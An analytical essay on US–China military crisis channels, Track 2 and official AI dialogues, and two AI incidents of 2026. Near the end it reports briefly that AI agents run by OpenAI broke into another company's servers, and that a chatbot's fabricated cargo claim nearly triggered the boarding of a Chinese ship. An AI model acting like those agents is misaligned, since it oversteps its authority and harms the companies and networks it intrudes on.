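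China had no duty to notify Washington. It is not a party to the 1988 US–Soviet agreement on launch notices, and the 2014 memorandum doesn't cover missile tests. But it has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, so it does not object to notification as such. The notice also avoided most of the difficulties of a crisis call, because Chinese officials knew the date, could clear the wording in advance, and did not need an American to answer in real time. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) considers building on such practices through a new bilateral agreement, one among the five recognised nuclear powers, or an expansion of existing agreements.

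In November 2024 Dong refused to meet Austin in Laos, and China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. This was the first breakdown in the talks in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Officers from the two countries still met in Shanghai under the maritime agreement the following April, after Trump had returned to office.

### The memorandum promised in September 2026

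In November 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong and announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual, unlikely to have much practical effect. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two militaries made a somewhat more specific promise, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. At the same summit, the two countries also agreed to set up an AI incident channel.

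The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, in which officers and defence officials discuss how to contact each other in an emergency, did part of this work. It met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese side. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

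The American statement calls the meeting annual, but China's defence ministry, quoted by the Global Times (2026), calls it the fourth. The group dates from 2020, so it has met less than once a year on average. Neither government's account mentions the memorandum. Asked by a reporter about rumours that Hegseth and the American Pacific commander might soon visit China, the ministry's spokesman said only that the two sides were in contact about exchanges at various levels.

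Negotiators were trying to finish a memorandum on preventing military incidents before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Four days before that meeting, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profil*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. The *Profil* article attributes this to unnamed sources. If it is right, Beijing's reluctance was not the main obstacle this time, unlike in most of the link's history.

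The presidents met for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but does not mention the military memorandum. No public report of a signing was known by early December 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit would be a natural occasion to sign the memorandum.

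Neither side has published a draft, so it is unclear whether the memorandum would change the rule that lets either military refuse a call. A proposal by the risk analyst Christian Ruhl would get around the rule by adding a text line on which the receiving side could acknowledge a message without replying to it. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that an American explanation had arrived while his superiors were still deciding what to say.

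## Unofficial dialogues, from Pugwash to AI safety

Ruhl works outside government, so no official has to respond to his proposal. Ideas like his mostly reach governments through people who know both the subject and someone in office. In Track 2 talks, these people can learn what the other government would reject and work out what each side means by its terms. Some of them later take office.

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in American–Chinese talks on AI, explains the appeal of unofficial dialogues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", and a government can disown anything non-officials come up with. This deniability also makes the talks' influence hard to prove, because governments seldom say when they have taken an idea from them and participants have good reason to claim credit.

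### Pugwash and missile defence

In July 1957, 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting, which became the first of the Pugwash Conferences. Attendance was by invitation. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, write that the scientists hoped to pass their findings discreetly to governments through political contacts. They had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while critics in the West called them naive or communist stooges.

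The best-known case for their influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Both superpowers were developing them in the 1960s. Some American scientists concluded that these defences would make the arms race worse, because the cheapest way to counter them was to build more missiles. They also thought ABMs would give an advantage to whoever struck first. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 missiles and defences that can stop 200. If one side fires everything, 800 missiles get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 850 of the other's missiles on the ground, only 150 are left to fire back, and its defences can stop them all.

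In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences. Each could keep two defence sites, a limit they lowered to one in 1974. The usual account of Pugwash's part in the treaty comes from political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In his account, American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists that missile defences were dangerous, and the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders.

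Rani, a researcher, examined this account step by step in 2022 and found strong evidence that the Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings.

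But American officials were making the same case. Timerbaev (2023) was a Soviet diplomat whose superior told him to collect these approaches. He thinks the first came on 16 January 1964, when Robert McNamara and the head of the US arms control agency spoke to the Soviet ambassador. Moscow also heard about appeals to Pugwash scholars. A Soviet leader who came to accept the idea could have got it from either source.

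### Three days in Moscow, December 1967

A smaller American–Soviet group had grown out of Pugwash, and a written record of its meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967 survives. The Americans were in close touch with their government. In October their chairman, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, wrote to McNamara that Kosygin had reportedly approved the visit. Doty (1967) added that the Soviets thought that official talks would probably have to wait for the 1968 American election but that scientists could start at once.

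Officials briefed the Americans on 5 December. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the specialists on the Soviet Union there thought the most useful result would be to bring Moscow into official talks. They also suggested arguing that the United States was developing missiles with multiple warheads because it was uncertain about Soviet missile defences. In Moscow, Aleksandr Shchukin, deputy chief of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, said he did not believe this and asked whether the Americans really did. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said yes. Rathjens may well have believed it regardless of the briefing, but the exchange shows how closely an unofficial visitor could follow an official line.

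*U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American record of the meeting, shows that the Soviets were only partly persuaded. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, argued that both countries would keep improving the range and accuracy of their missiles regardless of defences, though he conceded that defences might affect how many missiles they had. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the Soviet chairman, saw "a definite advance" in the American position because the Americans were now willing to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles together, as the Soviets had long wanted.

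The Soviets had written an agenda that already included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin". Only six months earlier, the Soviet premier, Kosygin, had rejected McNamara's case against missile defence in person, so the scientists had apparently changed their position before he did.

The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists a first deputy defence minister, a General Staff officer and a KGB colonel among the observers, who sat silently at the back. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, who spoke at length about Vietnam. He became national security adviser 13 months later and helped negotiate the treaty. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to the official arms talks.

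### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is weakest for the Soviet leaders themselves. Doty told McNamara he could not be sure that his contacts were connected to the people who made decisions, and hardly any record survives of the advice those people received. Matthew Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to notes of an interview with him (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy). Millionshchikov wrote a report in 1972 on Pugwash's first fifteen years, but he was trying to justify continued government support, according to a scholarly review on ISSF. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, Joseph Rotblat names ABMs as a case where one could see the Russians learning, but he ran Pugwash for many years and was also judging his own work.

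Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control success and may have stopped believing that missile defence would work. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders' technical advisers had all given up on ABMs or that some were still hopeful. In the first case, the leaders would have accepted limits without hearing the scientists' argument. In the second, the argument was probably crucial. She still calls the case a big win for Track 2, but a commenter on her study objected that this was hard to reconcile with a roughly even chance that the scientists made no difference. Rani chose Pugwash because it looked like a success, so the average dialogue probably achieves less.

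The change among the scientists seems to have been real and lasting. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a new missile defence, and Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking their American colleagues whether they had changed their minds since the treaty. The Americans replied that they had not, as the physicist Frank von Hippel, who helped draft the reply, recounts in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025).

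The Dartmouth Conferences, which the American editor Norman Cousins started in 1960, brought together public figures and business leaders as well as scholars. The conferences probably mattered less for missile defence. When participants met in Kiev in 1971, while official negotiators were working on the ABM Treaty, their main topics were trade, the environment and the United Nations.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

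In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders. American participants have included Ryan Hass, who worked on China in the Obama White House, and Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon.

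According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of key terms, which made it hard to understand each other's views precisely. Official positions on autonomous weapons illustrate the problem. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China listed several characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A weapon with an off switch could therefore meet the Pentagon's definition but not fit China's description, so the two governments could agree to restrict "autonomous weapons" and mean different things.

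The two teams set out each country's definitions side by side so that readers could see the differences, and did not try to negotiate a single definition for each term. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They published the first part that August, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The nine terms added in March 2025 came from a list of 20 terms about AI risk that the teams had proposed in Munich that February, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

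The work is slow, but it helps to show which disagreements are about more than words. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the exercise let the teams "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". The governments now face the same problem. In September 2026 the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, which had interviewed Track 2 participants and people close to the Chinese negotiators, listed likely topics for the official November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first was what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.

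Members of both delegations have also written papers on military AI, such as Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In the summer of 2026, Edelman and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, jointly described the dialogue at a UN conference in Geneva.

### From an unofficial table to an official text

The easiest proposal to trace is that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Brookings reported that the two teams agreed on this. Seven months later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima.

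The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the two governments, but there is no public evidence that either took the principle from it. Washington did not need to, because American policy had promised since 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear use. At most, the talks may have shown American officials that Chinese experts would accept such a statement, and helped those experts argue for it in Beijing.

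Supporters claim more than this. A commentary on China-US Focus says Track 2 talks laid "an important foundation" for official dialogue on AI. The teams did discuss many of the right subjects, and Brookings published suggestions for officials shortly before the first government meeting in May 2024. But even after four and a half years of unofficial talks, the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda, according to Hass, who calls the meeting "shambolic".

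It is similarly unclear whose advice led the two governments to agree on an AI incident channel in September. Xiao wrote in May 2026 that the countries could strengthen communication about "major AI incidents", but she was not the first to suggest something similar.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together well-known AI scientists from China and the West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with Pugwash and names the Safe AI Forum as the organiser. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* lists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua among the participants in the first meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, each of which ended with a public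 statement.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Governments should register powerful models and require the shutdown of any that cross agreed limits. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. |
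| Venice, September 2024 | Governments should agree on emergency preparations, including incident reporting. Developers should demonstrate that their systems are safe, and funders should support independent research on verification. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before deployment. Countries should set red lines that others can verify and invest in systems that are safe by design. |

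Public statements are easier to assess than private persuasion because anyone can compare them with what governments later do. No government is known to have adopted the one-third rule. The incident reporting proposed in Venice resembles the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up two years later, but the scientists wanted a much broader system among many countries.

The Beijing statement is probably the most interesting for US–China relations, because leading Chinese scientists endorsed specific limits on AI. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory at Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, at Beijing and Venice. Their agreement shows that scientists from both countries can agree on the dangers. Their governments may not accept the same limits, and the statements include no means of enforcing them.

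Other exchanges have stayed closer to technical research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, sets out work on testing AI systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them and building secure places to evaluate them. Agreeing on research priorities is easier than agreeing on red lines, because nobody has to give anything up. Yuyuan Tantian also mentions several unnamed organisations that carry ideas between the two countries. It also mentions Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who suggested that his state could try out cooperation before Washington did.

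### Objections to unofficial talks

Chinese participants may not be free to say what they think. In her essay of May 2026, Xiao criticises American talk of "winning the AI race" and praises China's openness to dialogue, but she does not criticise Beijing. Readers cannot tell whether she would say the same in private. Soviet scientists faced this problem too, and their government at first hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda. But at a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs while a Soviet military official argued against them, and their leaders learned of the dispute. Officials are more likely to listen to participants who are close to their government, even though those participants may say less abroad.

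The absence of serving officers is harder to excuse. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, suggests that retired officers can help discuss risks and decisions in a crisis. They know how a headquarters works, but may never have used the AI systems now entering service. Under the Soviet arrangement of 1967, generals listening from the back at least heard the arguments directly, although the Americans could not find out what the generals thought of them.

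Critics also complain that the same people meet again and again. Pugwash suggests that this can be useful, since the head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind only after repeated conversations. Hass says that progress over seven years of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. But repetition can also make agreement look wider than it is, since Yao's signature on a third statement is little evidence of what other Chinese scientists believe.

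The worry about intelligence gathering is well founded. At the December 1967 briefing, American officials named Soviet weapons they wanted to know more about, including mobile missiles and a suspected defence system near Tallinn. The Soviets also collected information. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who attended later meetings of the group, recalls that the Russians sometimes left the Americans alone in the room and assured them that "no word would be missed". The Americans took this to mean that someone was recording them.

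Guest and Williams warn that participants in AI talks might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how advanced their country's systems are. For example, discussing how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons could show what such help would look like. Organisers can reduce the danger by choosing topics carefully. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams compared definitions that their governments had already published, which gave away little. Some eavesdropping may even help, since officials are meant to hear eventually what was said at a Track 2 meeting.

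Finally, a government can use unofficial talks to look cooperative while it avoids negotiating. The Soviets offered scientists' meetings in 1967 while putting off official talks, although official arms talks opened in November 1969. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks official dialogue matters even if it starts small, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he made the point in October, after Beijing had given its approval a second time.

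## The first official US–China AI talks, 2024 to May 2026

Xi Jinping had first approved official talks on AI in November 2023, when he and President Joe Biden met in Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists this as one of three deals from the summit, along with restored military contacts and cooperation against fentanyl. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, believes that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely wanted a channel. But he told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process.

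### The Geneva meeting

The envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led a team from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

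The two governments had described the agenda differently before the meeting. American officials told reporters that the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They expected no concrete results and ruled out joint research. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and one official said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", as CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a broader agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item could have covered export controls.

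Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Their account is probably mostly American, since the only attendee the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department.

Analysts often blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both teams lacked technical expertise. The published lists name departments and only a few individuals, so they don't settle which account is right. But China sent officials from its internet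 regulator and its science ministry, so Singer's contrast between the two delegations looks too simple. A better explanation is that the delegations had instructions to discuss different subjects.

Each government published its own account afterwards. The American account is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Geopolitechs' *China's readout* translates the Chinese one.

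| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern |
| Rules for the world | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A framework in which the United Nations plays the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
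| What should follow | Open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Carrying out what the two leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Each government published its own complaint but not the other's. The Americans had told reporters beforehand that they would object to Beijing's use of AI, so they too wanted more than a technical conversation.

Sullivan (2026) concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified risks that needed further work. When he visited Beijing in August 2024, he and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", China Daily reported. They also arranged a video call between military commanders. The call went ahead in September, but the second round of AI talks never took place.

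### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi reached one understanding on AI. On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). On other military uses of AI, they said only that countries should consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

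The United States had already made this promise on its own, so only China's agreement was new. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, had called strict human control "a low bar to clear" (quoted in Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Sullivan says the statement still took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, at least six months before Geneva. The Geneva dialogue can therefore only have been one step towards the statement, although the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the dialogue produced it.

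The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a leader decides, other people and machines have to detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real, choose targets and prepare options. AI could do all of that without contradicting the statement, provided a person gives the order. Yeltsin was fully in control of the decision during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, and the danger was that he might act on a false warning. A leader with only a few minutes, a high-confidence computer warning of incoming missiles and a list of recommended strikes may have little real control over the decision.

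The statement also doesn't define "human control" or specify which human must have it. The two presidents promised much less than to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons", as the Los Angeles Times describes the accord. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications would be unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries instead agree on specific red lines and ways of assessing risk, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

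Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word. Satellites can count missile silos, but Sullivan points out that counting algorithms, or working out everything a given algorithm can do, is far harder. An inspector would need access to a rival's nuclear command system, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. Engineers could also change the software after the inspector left.

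*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the statement as two parallel declarations rather than an agreement. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The lack of verification is therefore less serious, since no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf. But if one side suspected that the other had automated its forces to respond faster, the statement would do little to reassure it.

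In Fearon's terms, the statement is close to cheap talk, because neither side gave up anything it wanted to do. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Sullivan acknowledged neither country was about to hand its weapons over to AI. He did identify a small downside for Beijing, which was openly departing from the position of its partner Russia, an opponent of similar language in international bodies. That suggests Xi wanted the statement, but it doesn't show what the Chinese military has installed.

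Supporters mostly value it as a precedent. Sullivan calls it "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI while competing over it. No further talks followed in the next year and a half, which gave his view little support. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

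### Two years without talks

Just after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024) in Singapore warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them, but that they were "far more laissez-faire" about AI and did not seem interested. He has an interest in blaming his successors, though, and his own administration had eight months after Geneva to hold a second round. Beijing's lack of urgency probably mattered too.

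The Asia Society mostly blames the end of the talks on how Washington staffed them. White House officials and a State Department envoy were responsible for the talks, and the envoy's post did not survive the change of administration. Neither had the technical capacity or the authority over AI models that might have made the talks permanent. By contrast, the American body that tests advanced models survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staffing helps explain why the talks did not continue by default, but Trump's officials could have assigned them to someone else, so their lack of interest seems more important.

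Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 without restarting the AI talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called for reviving the talks.

American officials became more interested after 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times, a meeting with the heads of the largest American banks about their exposure alarmed Bessent. Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". On 10 May a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had with China in other fields, but had not decided what form it should take.

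### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef but does not mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) does not mention it either. On 19 May a reporter from Chinese state television asked about AI, and a ministry spokesman replied that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026).

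Bessent had given more detail, saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. He thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks. But the governments published no agenda, date or list of participants, and Lim and Kok describe the dialogue as discussed in May but not formalised. On 14 July, a few days after Bessent's eight-week estimate had passed, MacCarthy and Schonander were still reporting a rumour about whom Beijing might send to the first meeting.

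The Asia Society takes Washington's failure to publish a parallel announcement as a sign that American institutions were less prepared. Domestic politics may also explain it. Shortly before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Senators of both parties told Semafor afterwards that they were open to a dialogue, but Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, feared it would lead to intellectual property theft.

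### The dispute over export controls

Washington wanted to discuss AI risks without discussing chips, mainly because advanced chips help China build more powerful AI, including for its military. If the United States sold China more of them in return for safety promises, China could use the chips at once, but Washington could not easily verify that the promises were kept. Singer argues that Washington should reject any such "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024.

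The Los Angeles Times reports that many in Washington now also think earlier negotiations with China put American companies at a disadvantage, including those over its entry into the World Trade Organization and President Barack Obama's talks on cybersecurity. In their view, China wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. They add that China should not need concessions to reduce a danger to itself. A criminal group could use a powerful model to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls, says such controls would not prevent cooperation on safety.

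Beijing sees the chip controls and the safety proposals as parts of one policy. Sullivan says the Chinese "naturally" regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Their suspicion is understandable, because the United States openly tries to stay ahead, withholds the chips China would need to catch up, and then proposes limits on the most advanced systems. If China accepted those limits while it was behind, it might stay behind permanently.

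Chinese officials also say that safety rules should leave room for development and for wider access to the technology. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) calls on the two countries to advance AI "development and governance" together. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods as equals and to keep to high-risk subjects, without using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

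The two countries also disagreed about which risks were urgent. Chinese companies have concentrated on using AI in factories and services, while the leading American companies are trying to build systems that can do any intellectual work a person can. Chinese officials could therefore see losing control of such a system as an American problem. Remler doubts that Chinese companies chose their path, since the heads of China's top laboratories complain of a shortage of computing power. If he is right, Chinese officials had good reason to bring up chips in Geneva and to play down the dangers of systems that Chinese companies could not yet build.

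Washington's principle is hard to defend as fair, because the US reserved the right to complain about China's use of AI while refusing to discuss its own chip controls. Separating the subjects is easier to defend on practical grounds, because neither government was ready to compromise on chips in 2024 and arguing about them used up time the delegates could have spent on dangers they shared.

By May 2026 chips seemed less of an obstacle. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" at the summit. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) explains that Beijing had been restricting imports of American chips so that Chinese companies would rely on domestic ones. Greer's account may be incomplete, since Fudan University quotes an American remark that the subject "did come up". Still, the presidents agreed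 to talk about AI without any announced concession on chips. Singer adds that China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

The dispute could return over access to the models themselves. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but most Chinese developers release theirs for anyone to download and modify. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to stop this as another attempt to hold China back. Anthropic had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users,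 so Chinese officials would have to discuss the dangers of a model their experts could not examine.

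## Two AI incidents of 2026 that a rival could have misread

In the spring of 2026, when Washington and Beijing had no working dialogue on AI, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. In July, a large group of AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another American company. The first incident nearly caused a confrontation between the two governments, and the second would have been very hard to explain to Beijing if the agents had broken into a Chinese network instead.

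### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The article relies on four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

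The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

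Shortly before the boarding, somebody examined the report more closely and the military called off the operation. Later accounts disagree about who it was. The CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) credit unnamed "officials". If they were acting on a hunch rather than following a routine check, a similar error might not be caught next time.

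Much else is unknown. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, although *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), in the Chinese-language Global Times (环球时报), gives the supposed destination as Iran. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions, and no American official has publicly confirmed or denied the story. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the incident, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网. The two governments agreed later that month to set up an AI incident channel, but neither has publicly tied the agreement to the ship.

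One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is probably too strong, since American forces had recently taken Chinese goods bound for Iran without starting a war. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) describes how a special operations team stopped a ship off Sri Lanka and confiscated Chinese-made parts that could make missiles more accurate. In April 2026 the United States seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and President Donald Trump said it held "a gift from China". AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) reports that Beijing denied this. But boarding a Chinese ship by force and finding nothing would have been more serious, and if anyone had fired a shot, both governments would have faced a crisis involving deaths.

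The earlier seizures also help explain why officers believed the report. The officers had found Chinese parts bound for Iran before, so a chatbot's claim that there were more matched their expectations.

### How much of the mistake was the chatbot's

Chinese internet users accused the American military of blaming AI for its own bad habits, 环球时报 reports. They cited the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons and the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. An even closer precedent is the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American intelligence agencies were sure of it, and the ship spent weeks in and around the Gulf before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and found none of the chemicals.

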